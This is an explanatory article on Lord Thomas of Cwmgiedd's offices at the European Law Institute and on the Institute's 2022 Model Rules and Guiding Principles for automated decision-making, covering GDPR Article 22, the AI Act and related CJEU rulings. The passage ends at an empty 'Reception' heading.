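# Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd and the European Law Institute's work on automated decision-making

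## Lord Thomas's role at the European Law Institute

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd (John Thomas), a former Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, was First Vice-President of the European Law Institute (ELI) from September 2019 to September 2023. The ELI is an independent non-profit organisation, founded in 2011 and run from Vienna, that drafts non-binding model laws and principles and advises European lawmakers.

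In 2022 the Institute published two texts on decisions that computers make or help to make. The Model Rules would require public authorities to study the effects of an algorithmic system before they use it. The Guiding Principles are twelve short rules for public and private users of automated decision-making (ADM). ADM covers any computational process, with or without AI, that turns inputs into outputs such as ratings, recommendations or decisions.

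The opening pages of the European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) and of the paper *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) list Lord Thomas as the Institute's First Vice-President. He is sometimes described as its President, but Pascal Pichonnaz, a Swiss law professor, is listed in that office in both texts and held it when they appeared.

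### Offices and dates

Lord Thomas practised as a barrister until 1996, sat in the High Court and the Court of Appeal until 2013, and then led the judiciary of England and Wales as Lord Chief Justice until 2017. He was a founding member of the European Law Institute (ELI). In September 2017, a few weeks before he left the bench, he stood for its Executive Committee, which runs the Institute between meetings of its larger bodies. He came first in the ballot with 34 votes. According to the ELI's *Minutes of the Council Meeting* (2017), he told voters that digital law was very close to his heart and that he wanted more judges and practitioners to join.

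He became First Vice-President two years later, when a change to the statute created two vice-presidencies in place of one. The Council, the Institute's governing body, elected him unopposed on 5 September 2019, with one abstention. The European Law Institute's *Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2019) summarise his speech to the Council that day, which was about management. He said he had carried out the Institute's self-evaluation and worked with the then President, Christiane Wendehorst, to bring projects under closer control, because "we live or die by our reputation on projects".

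The Council re-elected him as Vice-President on 11 February 2021, for two years from that September. The European Law Institute's *ELI Council Elects Next ELI President, Vice-Presidents and Treasurer* (2021) does not mention that he already held the post, so a reader could easily date the start of his vice-presidency two years too late.

| Term (September to September) | Lord Thomas's office | President |
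|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Ordinary member of the Executive Committee | Christiane Wendehorst |
| 2019–2021 | First Vice-President | Christiane Wendehorst |
| 2021–2023 | First Vice-President | Pascal Pichonnaz |

The European Law Institute's *2023 Executive Committee Elections* (2023) records that Anne Birgitte Gammeljord, a Danish lawyer, took over as First Vice-President in September 2023. Pichonnaz remained President until September 2025. His successor was Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a professor of commercial law in Madrid who wrote the Guiding Principles.

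### The Institute's bodies and what they decide

The European Law Institute has around 1,800 individual members, including judges, academics and practising lawyers. It also has institutional members, such as courts and professional associations. Under its *Articles of Association* (2022), members are either Fellows, who vote, or Observers, who may attend and speak. The Fellows elect a Council of up to 56 people. The Council chooses the Institute's projects, approves its budget and elects its officers, who then sit on the Council by right.

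The Executive Committee has seven members: the President, two Vice-Presidents, the Treasurer and three others. It represents the Institute, carries out the Council's decisions and publishes official statements once the competent bodies have approved them. The President chairs the meetings of the members, the Council and the committee, and has the deciding vote if the committee ties. A Vice-President votes in the Council and the committee, takes on whatever the President delegates, and can legally bind the Institute by signing together with the President. The office has no separate portfolio and does not make its holder the author or sponsor of a given text.

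A full project normally goes through what the Articles call the regular procedure:

1. The Council adopts the project and appoints one or more Reporters, who lead the drafting.
2. It normally also appoints advisers and assessors, or sets up a consultative committee of members.
3. The Council votes on the finished draft.
4. The Fellows vote on it, with at least three weeks to do so. They can accept or reject the text but cannot amend it.

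The Institute may publish the result as its official statement only after both votes. An accelerated procedure for urgent matters needs only the Council's vote. These Articles took effect in July 2022, shortly after the approval of the two texts on automated decisions, but the Institute was already sending only some texts to its members for a vote. At the Council meeting of December 2021, a report on business and human rights needed only the Council's approval, while principles on digital assets had to go on to the members.

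The Model Rules went through the regular procedure. Marek Wierzbowski, a Polish lawyer and professor, chaired a team of nine. The three Reporters were Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, and the law professors Paul Craig and Jens-Peter Schneider. The team met seventeen times between April 2020 and November 2021. It also held three meetings with an advisory committee of eighteen and two with a consultative committee of about forty. The European Law Institute's *Council Decision CD 2022/2* of 22 January 2022 approved the draft and made publication conditional on the members' approval.

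Innovation Papers are a lighter format, which the Council authorised as a pilot in July 2020. The European Law Institute's *ELI Innovation Paper Call 2022* (2022) describes how the series works. Papers typically run to no more than ten pages, need not rest on comprehensive research and may be tentative. A member or small team proposes a topic, and the Executive Committee picks a proposal. The author then discusses a draft with the Council, and the whole membership has a month to comment but does not vote. The Council endorses or rejects the revised paper.

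That call was for the third paper in the series. The Institute was still adjusting the procedure when it invited proposals for the second, which became the Guiding Principles, but the main features were the same. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell wrote the paper with comments from members, and the Council approved it on 22 April 2022. The European Law Institute's *Council Decision CD 2022/9* (2022) is one sentence long and does not require a members' vote. The paper was published on 9 May. The Model Rules therefore carry more of the Institute's authority than the Guiding Principles do, although both bear its name.

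### His part in the two texts

The Model Rules list every member of the project team, the advisory committee and the consultative committee, as well as who attended each team meeting. Lord Thomas does not appear in these lists, though Pichonnaz does, as one of four assessors. The Guiding Principles have a single named author.

Lord Thomas attended the Council meeting of 1 December 2021 at which Clément and Schneider presented the nearly finished Model Rules. The European Law Institute's *Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2021) list Pichonnaz, the two Reporters and the assessors Fryderyk Zoll and Ilaria Pretelli as speakers on the item, but record no remark on it by Lord Thomas. He did speak that day as an assessor on a report about freedom of expression, and later about the Institute's limited resources, which would require hard choices between future projects.

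Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell welcomed participants to the Institute's webinar on the draft Model Rules on 25 November 2021, according to the European Law Institute's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration* (2021). Lord Thomas chaired a different session in the same series of three, whose other two sessions were on climate justice and on business and human rights. The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles* (2022) reports that Pichonnaz chaired the launch of the Guiding Principles on 30 May 2022 and gave the opening remarks, and it does not mention Lord Thomas.

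These records contain no sign that he chaired, introduced or commented on either text. They do not cover the Executive Committee's discussions or show how he voted when the Council approved the texts. As an officer, he shared responsibility for what the Institute issued.

Such evidence does exist for another project, the *ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy: Data Transactions and Data Rights*, which the Institute wrote with the American Law Institute, the older body on which it was modelled. *Lord John Thomas*, a page on the project's website, gives his title as Project Chair for the ELI. His American counterpart was Steven O. Weise, and Wendehorst was among the Reporters. The Principles cover dealings in which one party supplies data to another or shares it, and the claims that people and businesses may have against whoever controls data, such as a claim to access. This is a different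 subject from the control of automated decisions. Like the Institute's other texts, the Principles are not law. The ELI's members approved them on 27 September 2021, and Pichonnaz thanked Lord Thomas for his work on them at the December Council meeting.

### Article 22 GDPR and the AI Act

Both texts of 2022 respond to two EU laws, and Lord Thomas has commented on both in Parliament.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if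 the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. A decision in which a human takes a real part falls outside the article because it is not based "solely" on automated processing. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell describes Article 22 as the long-standing centrepiece of the EU's approach to automated decisions, but finds the rules as a whole scattered, partial in scope and unharmonised.

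The AI Act is the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties beginning to apply in stages. Article 22 gives a right to the person facing a decision, while the AI Act mainly places duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. These duties increase with the risk. The Act bans some practices and allows high-risk systems, such as many of those used in recruitment or credit scoring, subject to strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems, the only duty is to disclose that they are AI, and most systems face few duties or none. The Act was still a draft when the ELI approved its two texts, so their comments on it refer to the proposal and to amendments then under discussion.

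### Speeches in the House of Lords

Lord Thomas sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher, without a party. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, including a version of Article 22. In late 2024, Clause 80 of the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill proposed to loosen that article. It would have kept the general restriction for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, and allowed other fully automated decisions subject to safeguards. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who follows technology law, called the clause one of the Bill's more controversial elements.

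In committee on 16 December 2024, Lord Thomas supported a proposal to remove the clause. He said, "The retrograde step of watering down Article 22 is to be deplored" (Hansard, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, 2024). He had also tabled his own amendment to keep a broader role for human intervention where it is important. He saw no justification for weakening the rule while it was so unclear how AI could affect automated decisions.

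He also complained that nobody could understand the Bill. He called the legislation "ghastly", said it imposed huge costs on small businesses, and challenged the government's lawyers to draft an opening clause setting out its principles in plain terms. At second reading on 19 November, he had cited the EU AI Act as a warning that laws written in hard terms can go out of date very quickly.

He took a similar line in a speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, supporting Lord Holmes's private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. Lord Thomas wanted consistent standards across all markets, an independent regulator, and a right of access to the processes by which AI makes decisions about a person. He argued that with proper enforcement, Britain would not need the EU's "elaborate mechanism" of regulating individual products. He also defended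 self-regulation backed by the courts and Parliament, though he conceded that it had had a terrible reputation since the failures in the financial markets.

Lord Thomas did not mention the ELI or either of its texts in his speech on Article 22 or the one on Lord Holmes's Bill. His views only partly overlap with the Institute's work. The Guiding Principles also call for human oversight and human review of significant decisions. But the Model Rules, with their screening questionnaires, expert boards and supervisory authority, are much more elaborate than the short, principle-based law he asked Parliament to write.

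## The Model Rules for public authorities, 2022

The Model Rules are a draft law of sixteen articles, with questionnaires in the annexes and comments by the drafters. They would normally require public authorities to assess algorithmic systems before using them. The EU, a member state, a region or a country outside the EU could adopt them. Wierzbowski's team, with Clément, Craig and Schneider as Reporters, drafted them in a project that the European Law Institute dates from May 2020 to February 2022.

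### The problem

The European Law Institute's Model Rules begin with the observation that when a public body uses an algorithm to help make a decision, it is often no longer possible to identify the person or institution that made it. The rules are intended to protect the right to good administration, which includes a person's right to a hearing, to reasons and to see the file.

*Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making* (Gontarz, 2023) describes a Polish system that shows the difficulty. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Profile II gave access to training, apprenticeships and postgraduate study, while people in Profile III got no attractive help. In some cases a disability or single motherhood was enough to put someone in Profile III. The authorities kept the questions and the algorithm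 secret because they feared people would learn which answers to give, but the campaign group Panoptykon obtained and published the questions.

The courts could correct individual cases. A companion article in Polish, Gontarz's *Środki ochrony praw jednostki wobec wdrażania algorytmicznych systemów decyzyjnych do administracji publicznej* (2023), recounts the case of a woman who was refused a study grant because of her profile. A court in Poznań quashed the refusal in 2016, but the profiling continued. Ending it required a ruling of the Constitutional Tribunal in 2018 and an act of parliament in 2019.

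The Model Rules provide for examining the whole system in advance. Their basic procedure comes from EU environmental law, which requires an assessment of large building and infrastructure projects. They also draw on Canada's rules for automated decisions in government and on a checklist for trustworthy AI by an expert group that advised the European Commission.

### Systems covered

The Rules apply to any computational process that makes a decision for a public authority or supports a human decision. The drafters avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because people often disagree about whether a given program qualifies, and because conventional programs can also do harm. The algorithm in the Polish profiling system, for example, did little more than add up points. Ziółkowska and Wierzbowski, who were both on the drafting team, give another reason in *Ocena wpływu wykorzystania sztucznej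 inteligencji w administracji publicznej* (2022), arguing that a procedure built around effects will stay usable even if the technology changes drastically.

The Rules also cover systems that only support a decision, which makes them much wider than Article 22 GDPR, which is limited to solely automated decisions. The drafters reasoned that a program that prepares data or proposes an outcome can strongly influence the official who signs the decision. The Rules apply whether or not the system processes personal data.

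"Decision" is also a broad term in the Rules, covering warnings and advice, secret surveillance, and policy changes such as placing cameras in a district where a program has detected more crime. The Rules apply to private companies that perform public functions, but to courts only in their administrative work. The drafters supported assessments for systems used in judicial work, such as those that predict reoffending, but thought that the supervision they had designed would conflict with judicial independence.

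### The procedure

Most of the duties fall on the "implementing authority", the public authority that uses or intends to use the system. If a finance ministry instructs local tax offices to use a program, the ministry is responsible for the assessment.

The authority starts with two lists. Annex 1 is for systems that always need an assessment, with one part for those that are always high-risk, and Annex 2 is for exempt systems. The drafters left both lists empty because they considered the choice political, but they gave examples. Facial recognition, predictive policing and systems that determine eligibility for social security are typical candidates for Annex 1. Spell-checkers, antivirus software and common chatbots belong in Annex 2, as do some national security systems, though the drafters wanted legislators to use the national security exemption sparingly.

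If a system is on neither list, the authority screens it by filling in a mostly multiple-choice questionnaire. Each answer raises or lowers a risk score, and the total places the system in one of three classes. The authority must publish its answers online within two weeks, even if it doesn't have to do anything else.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Low risk | No impact assessment |
| Substantial risk | An impact assessment report, which the authority publishes |
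| High risk | The same report, plus an expert audit and a public consultation |

Before writing the report, the authority may carry out "scoping", which means deciding which issues need the closest study. It can ask the supervisory authority to do this, and must then give reasons if it departs from the advice. The authority cannot use scoping to leave a required topic out of the report.

Article 6 lists what the report must contain:

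- the system's purpose, its technology and the data behind it;
- how well it performs the public task, including the effect of poor data;
- its impact on individual rights, democracy, the environment and the authority's own staff, who may rely on it too much or too little;
- the measures taken on matters such as human control, accuracy across groups, security, explanation and redress;
- the level of risk, unless Annex 1 has already settled it;
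- whether the system is necessary and proportionate, and whether there are reasonable alternatives;
- a reasoned statement that its use is legal.

The standard questionnaire for this report has 36 questions, and a longer version adds detailed follow-ups. The report must cover benefits as well as risks. The drafters thought public debate neglects the benefits, but also that some authorities buy systems uncritically and waste money on them. They put the legality check last so that officials would consider all the effects before the narrower question of compliance. An authority can reuse material from other procedures, such as a data protection assessment under the GDPR.

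The supplier will hold much of the information, so it must hand over whatever the report requires, and the authority must write this duty into the purchase contract. The authority's own staff carry out the final tests on the equipment they will use in practice.

High-risk systems then go to an independent expert board. The supervisory authority appoints the board's members after an open call, and they must have no ties to the supplier or the implementing authority. Members can inspect the source code and training data and try out the system, but their main task is to judge the quality of the report. The drafters did not require a full audit of the system, partly to save time.

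The authority then holds a public consultation of at least 30 days, with the report and the audit available online. It must give people the system specifically affects a chance to take part, and it may also hold a public hearing. It must then consider the comments and issue a reasoned final opinion, which it publishes in an extended report together with the audit and a summary of the consultation. The documents stay online for as long as the system is in use and for at least a year after that.

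An authority may restrict access to source code and data to protect trade secrets or security interests, and it publishes an edited report if the full one contains secrets. People can still request the full report under ordinary freedom of information law, and the supervisory authority always receives it.

The authority must review a system when there are signs of serious harm that the report did not foresee. It must also review the system after six months of use, unless it has done so in the previous three months, and then every two years. The experts see the amended report, but the drafters considered a second public consultation excessive for changes that may be minor.

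An authority may skip the prior assessment, or only the audit and consultation, if it faces an imminent public emergency, delay would significantly harm the system's purpose, and the risk of going ahead does not outweigh the risk of waiting. It must carry out the assessment immediately after it starts using the system. The drafters had contact tracing and vaccination appointments during the Covid-19 pandemic in mind, and they excluded general threats of crime or terrorism.

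### A benefits system in the sample screening

The Model Rules include sample screening questions with sample values, not a complete questionnaire, but these are enough to work through an example. Suppose a city wants to use a program to decide who is eligible for a housing benefit. The supplier keeps the algorithm secret, and a wrongly refused family would find it hard to undo the effects. The city has consulted the affected communities about its definition of fairness, and another city has already assessed a similar system.

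| Sample question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Will the algorithm be a secret? | Yes | +1 |
| Is the impact reversible? | Difficult to reverse | +2 |
| Did the authority consult affected communities about fairness? | Yes | −1 |
| Has another authority assessed the same or a similar system? | Yes, a similar one | −4 |
| **Total** | | **−2** |

The Rules set no thresholds between low, substantial and high risk, so the total of −2 has no meaning until a legislator supplies them. The values are also provisional. For instance, the sample gives a secret algorithm "1 or higher", and the drafters wanted the deduction for earlier assessments to depend on the maximum possible score. They explained that they lacked the technical expertise and the political legitimacy to set the weights.

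The city might never reach this stage. If the legislator followed the drafters' suggestion and put social security eligibility in Annex 1, such a system would need an assessment whatever its score.

The example shows a weakness in the sample values. The deduction of 4 points for an earlier assessment is larger than the combined 3 points for secrecy and lasting harm. The drafters reasoned that a system becomes less risky once it is in wide use, but a similar program in another city may run on different data and under different rules. The deduction also requires the earlier assessment to have been made under the Model Rules, so the first authorities to apply them could not claim it. Without the deduction, the city's total would be +2.

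### Supervision and complaints

An independent supervisory authority would oversee the whole procedure and keep a public register of screening results and reports. A country could create a new body or give the job to its data protection authority.

If an authority uses a system without a proper assessment or repeat assessment, the supervisor first recommends a remedy, which may be to stop using the system. If the authority does not comply, the supervisor can go to court or, where the constitution allows it, issue a binding order to stop. The supervisor may overlook small procedural errors that did not affect the outcome.

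Members of the public can complain to the supervisor, which normally has three months to decide. They must have a sufficient interest in the matter or, in some legal systems, claim that the use of the system impairs one of their rights. Non-governmental organisations that meet the legal requirements can also complain. If the supervisor rejects the complaint or fails to answer, or if the authority ignores a recommendation to stop, the complainant can go to court. A person can also challenge an individual decision in court on the ground that the system behind it had no proper assessment.

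### A report and not a licence

The Model Rules state in their preface that an assessment "results in a report and not a licence". An authority that must carry out an assessment acts illegally if it does not, but once it has done so properly, it decides for itself whether to use the system.

They did this partly because public authorities use such different systems that one set of binding standards would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Maximum transparency, for example, might be technically impossible or too expensive in a given case, and the authority can explain this in its report. Ziółkowska and Wierzbowski present the assessment as a more flexible alternative to strict bans and orders. In their view, it also gives officials thorough knowledge of the system early on and avoids the difficulties of regulating developers. In slides on the European Law Institute rules from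 June 2022, Schneider describes the aim as a balance between innovation and risk management, and concedes that risk management means "some degree of bureaucracy".

Ziółkowska and Wierzbowski also point out that impact assessment has proved effective in environmental law. The comparison is limited because, under the EU directive from which the drafters borrowed, the assessment precedes a decision on whether to grant consent for the project, and the Model Rules have no consent stage.

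The obvious objection is that the authority assesses itself and may go ahead whatever it finds. The drafters confirm the second point in their comments, where they write that the supervisor should have no power to challenge the use of a system after a proper assessment, "regardless of its result". The supervisor can recommend that the authority stop, but cannot require it to.

The expert audit is a partial answer because it brings in people who do not depend on the authority and who can see the code. But the board only advises, as Gontarz notes. Also, unless Annex 1 lists the system as always high-risk, the audit and the consultation take place only if the authority's own report concludes that the risk is high. An authority that wants to avoid outside scrutiny therefore has a reason to rate its system lower. The supervisor could still intervene if the rating was so flawed that the assessment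 was not a proper one.

Publication makes it harder for an authority to ignore bad findings quietly. An authority that went ahead against the experts' advice would have to publish its reasons, and journalists, opposition politicians and claimants could use the documents.

Court review is the strongest of the three safeguards, but under the Rules it mostly concerns whether a proper assessment took place. Gontarz adds that a Polish administrative court that found the assessment defective could annul the decision, but could not order the authority to stop using the system. Only the complaint to the supervisor, followed by an appeal to the court, could do that. Gontarz considers this route necessary, but warns that unlimited complaints about systems that make decisions in bulk could overload the supervisor. He would limit individual complaints to people whose rights a decision has infringed,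 while giving organisations wider access.

Suppose a benefits office finds that its program makes more mistakes with disabled claimants, publishes that finding with a critical audit, and uses the program anyway. Nobody could use the Model Rules to stop it. A claimant could still sue under discrimination law, because the assessment does not make an unlawful system lawful, and the published report would probably be valuable evidence. The safeguards therefore work much better against an authority that skips the assessment or does it badly than against one that does it well and disregards the result.

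Gontarz nevertheless finds the model convincing on the whole. Polish administrative courts, unlike English courts, cannot review the lawfulness of an entire administrative system, and they can take only documentary evidence. An expert audit before a system comes into use would spare them technical questions they are badly equipped to answer. He points out that national legislators would still have to choose the supervisor and fill in both annexes.

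### Reception

The clearest official interest in the Model Rules came from Poland. According to the European Law Institute's *AI and Public Administration* (2022), the Office of the Prime Minister initiated a Polish translation, and the office's expert Sylwia Stefaniak worked on it with members of the drafting team. The Polish government put the translation on its website, but this did not commit it to adopting the rules.

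Schneider, one of the drafters, presented the Rules on 9 June 2022 at a webinar organised by two departments of the European Commission, the Joint Research Centre and the Directorate-General for Informatics. The webinar was part of a series on AI in the public sector. It gave the drafters an audience in the Commission, but it was not an endorsement by either department.

In February 2023 the Polish foundation Moje Państwo, which works on open government, published an assessment tool for public bodies. Siwanowicz-Suska, Kajalidis and Paszcza, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023), name a Dutch human rights assessment and the Canadian model as their inspiration. They do not mention the Model Rules, even in their list of sources, although the Polish translation had been out for months. Like the Model Rules, their form covers whether a decision is reversible and whether anyone has assessed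 similar systems. But both drew on the Canadian model, which could explain the resemblance, so the tool is not evidence that anyone used the Institute's work.

Gontarz's two articles are the most substantial outside analysis, since they test the Rules against an existing legal system. Practitioners have mostly just reported on them. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the broad definitions of "system" and "decision". Monckton Chambers' *Philip Moser QC on Advisory Committee as ELI adopts Model Rules* (2022) is a notice about one of the chambers' own barristers, who had advised the project. A blog post, *Algorithmic Law* (2022), is more critical in tone and describes the Rules in its subtitle as "a Disciplinary Ecology" around algorithmic systems.

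The European Law Institute's project page mentions the Polish translation and links to a list of events under its heading for events, translations and citations, but it names no law that adopts the Rules. The page is not a survey of legislation, so a legislature could still have borrowed from the Rules by 2026.

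## The Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making, 2022

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell wrote the twelve Guiding Principles as an Innovation Paper, with comments and examples. They cover far more users of ADM than the Model Rules do, but they do not provide for questionnaires, a supervisor or an assessment procedure.

The paper was a response to scattered EU rules on ADM. Besides Article 22 GDPR, a 2019 regulation required online platforms to explain their rankings to business users. The proposed Digital Services Act covered recommendations and content removal, and a proposed directive on platform work covered software that manages workers. These laws and drafts shared aims such as transparency and human oversight, but each applied only to certain sectors or systems. The paper offered one set of principles to guide both legislators and the organisations that use ADM.

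### Operators, affected persons and two kinds of output

The paper's broad definition of ADM is close to the one in the Model Rules and requires a system to work towards pre-defined objectives.

The operator is whoever controls the risks of a system and benefits from its use in a business or professional activity. A bank that uses purchased software to screen loan applicants is an operator. Public authorities can be operators too, but more specific rules on public services take precedence. The affected person is the individual or company that is subject to a decision or relies on an output.

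The principles apply both to outputs that inform a person's choice, such as a ranking of hotels, and to decisions about a person, such as refusing credit, closing an account or dismissing a worker. Some of the principles matter only for decisions about a person, which need stricter legal control.

This distinction can be hard to apply. A booking site's ranking only informs travellers, but a hotel that the site moves down the ranking may lose customers. The paper treats a downrated seller as a third party, but elsewhere it includes demotion among the decisions that directly affect a person. The classification matters because human review under Principle 10 is for affected persons.

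### Lawful use and legal validity

Several of the paper's examples concern insurance apps and can be combined into one useful test case for the principles. In this case, a health insurer's app gives applicants a questionnaire, tracks their social media behaviour to predict future illness, sets a premium, and decides whether to accept them. Customers must later use the app to report any change in their circumstances.

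**Principle 1** requires the operator to ensure that a system complies with the law that would apply to the same decision without automation. If a system cannot take account of everything the law requires, the operator must limit the automation. For example, a program that seizes a debtor's money after a court order would have to wait until the debtor's time to object had run out. The health insurer must likewise follow ordinary insurance law.

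**Principle 2** provides that, as a general rule, ADM is not legally invalid solely because it is automated. The idea comes from United Nations texts on electronic commerce, including a 2005 convention on electronic contracts. If the app accepts an applicant, neither side can escape the resulting contract merely because no employee approved it.

### Attribution and liability

Under **Principle 3**, a decision by the system counts as the operator's own. The insurer is therefore a party to the contract and cannot avoid the contract by blaming the software developer or a data supplier. It may still try to prove that the decision resulted from a system failure, inaccurate data or outside interference even though it took due care. Depending on the applicable law, that could void the decision or excuse the insurer from liability.

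**Principle 7** allocates the risk of harm or damage to the operator. This liability for losses is separate from attribution, which determines who is bound by a decision. If the app breaks down and never answers an applicant, who then falls ill without cover, there is no decision to attribute to the insurer, but the insurer still bears the risk of the loss under Principle 7.

The reasoning is that the operator profits from the system and is best placed to prevent harm. The principle is less strict than its wording suggests, because the commentary follows a model that the European Parliament proposed in October 2020. Under that model, strict liability applies only to high-risk systems, and operators of all other systems are liable only if they were at fault.

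The uninsured applicant would therefore have to rely on the insurer's fault, unless a legislator had listed the app as high-risk. If the insurer had taken proper care, the applicant could be left with the loss. The paper has no high-risk list of its own, and its examples don't make clear when fault is required. A university whose delivery drones crash "bears the risk", for instance, but the paper does not explain whether an injured person would have to prove fault. In practice, Principle 7 is clearer about whom to sue than about when the claim will succeed. Claimants can also still sue for breach of contract, or sue the producer of a defective product.

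### Disclosure, traceability and reasons

Principle 4 requires disclosure that a decision is automated, unless this is obvious or unnecessary in context, or the law grants an exemption. A customer who complains to a robot at a shop entrance does not need to be told, but someone who applies for a loan through a bank's app may not realise that no employee is involved. The duty also covers systems that only contribute to a decision, such as one that produces a credit score used in a loan application.

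**Principle 5** requires systems to be traceable, so that someone can reconstruct the steps that led to a particular decision. This differs from transparency, which gives people the general criteria. The insurer might say that it considers social media activity and still be unable to find out why its app refused a given applicant.

Traceability depends on records, so producers have to build logging into the system before they sell it. An operator must be able to trace an output for an audit, a complaint or a court case, but does not have to trace every output. In one of the paper's examples, a group of people accuse a tax authority's program of systematically rating non-nationals as more likely to evade tax. The authority must be able to trace all the challenged decisions and produce the evidence.

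Under **Principle 6**, a system's complexity or opacity does not excuse an arbitrary or unexplained decision. The explanation must be specific enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision, but the level of detail can be proportionate. A dismissal needs fuller reasons than the removal of a post that broke a platform's rules, and a ranking needs only disclosure of its criteria. When rejected applicants complain that the health insurance app is arbitrary, the insurer has to trace the refusals and give reasons for them.

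### Human alternatives, oversight and review

Under **Principle 8**, operators may not use automation in a way that blocks people's rights. In the paper's example, an insured person wants to report a change that should lower the premium, but the app offers only a fixed list of changes and there is no other way to contact the insurer. The insurer would have to provide a human alternative. People should also have a chance to object before an irreversible decision takes effect. In another example, a platform automatically deletes a user's account and all their work, and without the account the user can't access the complaints procedure.

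**Principle 9** requires reasonable human oversight of the system as a whole, but not a check of each decision, which would defeat the purpose of automation. A recruitment program that learns from past hiring needs regular checks for bias, while a program that assigns classrooms needs only occasional ones. The health insurer would need to look for unfair patterns in its refusals.

**Principle 10** provides for human review of selected significant decisions at the affected person's request. The paper describes a transport platform that automatically dismisses drivers who complete fewer than five rides in a week. A human reviewer could reverse the dismissal of a driver who had been on leave or had a faulty phone. A refusal of health insurance would also be a strong candidate for review.

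The commentary weakens this principle considerably. Operators may decide whether to offer review and on what conditions, unless the law in their sector requires it. An insurer with many doubtful refusals would have an incentive to keep those conditions narrow.

### Responsible use and proportion to risk

Under **Principle 11**, operators should consider the effects of their systems on society as well as comply with the law. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery company cuts drivers' pay by 30% if they do not beat the previous week's average delivery time by at least 2%, and accidents increase dramatically. The health insurer should consider whether people will stop discussing illness online if it uses their posts to assess them. Principle 11 uses "should" where most of the others use "shall", so it is closer to advice.

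Under **Principle 12**, how all the other principles apply depends on risk. An app that refuses health insurance needs more safeguards than one that recommends films. The same principles can therefore apply to very different systems, but the paper provides no risk classes or scoring method, so two operators could reach different conclusions about the same system.

### The Court of Justice on credit scores

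The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on two credit-scoring disputes that raise similar issues. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the agency supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender made the actual decision.

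The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

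The Guiding Principles had partly anticipated the problem, since Principle 4 covers scores that contribute to a decision and Principle 6 covers decisions that a system only assists. But they place the duty to explain on the operator, and if "operator" means the lender, the gap remains. The Court closed that gap by treating the agency's score as itself a decision. The ruling also shows that a rating can be both an input for one party and a decision about another, which the paper's distinction between two kinds of output does not fully capture.

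### Principle 2 and Article 22

Article 22 restricts certain decisions because no human took part in them, while under Principle 2 a decision is not invalid solely for that reason. The two can be reconciled because Principle 2 is only a general rule, and its commentary allows exceptions for decisions with serious effects. Principle 1 also requires compliance with the law, which includes Article 22.

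But Principle 2 permits automated decisions by default, whereas EU law prohibits serious ones about people unless an exception applies. The paper describes Article 22 as a right to object, which suggests that a decision stands until someone challenges it. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* explains that the Court instead found a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

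The paper also leaves the consequences of a breach unclear. Its comments on Principle 1 protect the validity of systems that fully comply with the law. But under Principle 2, breaching a specific duty, such as human review, does not affect validity unless the law provides for this, and Article 22 does not address the point. A rejected insurance applicant could not determine from the principles whether a refusal that breached Article 22 still had legal effect.

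### How much explanation a person can demand

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that SCHUFA did not settle how detailed an explanation has to be. That question came up in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little except that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed much more, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

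The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the ruling as requiring the company to describe the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data, but not to hand over the algorithm itself. If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

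This is close to Principle 6, which also requires reasons that people can understand and use. However, the paper's commentary does not address operators that withhold reasons to protect trade secrets, an issue central to the Austrian dispute. The similarity does not show that the paper influenced the Court, because both relied on the same provisions of the GDPR.

### Reception

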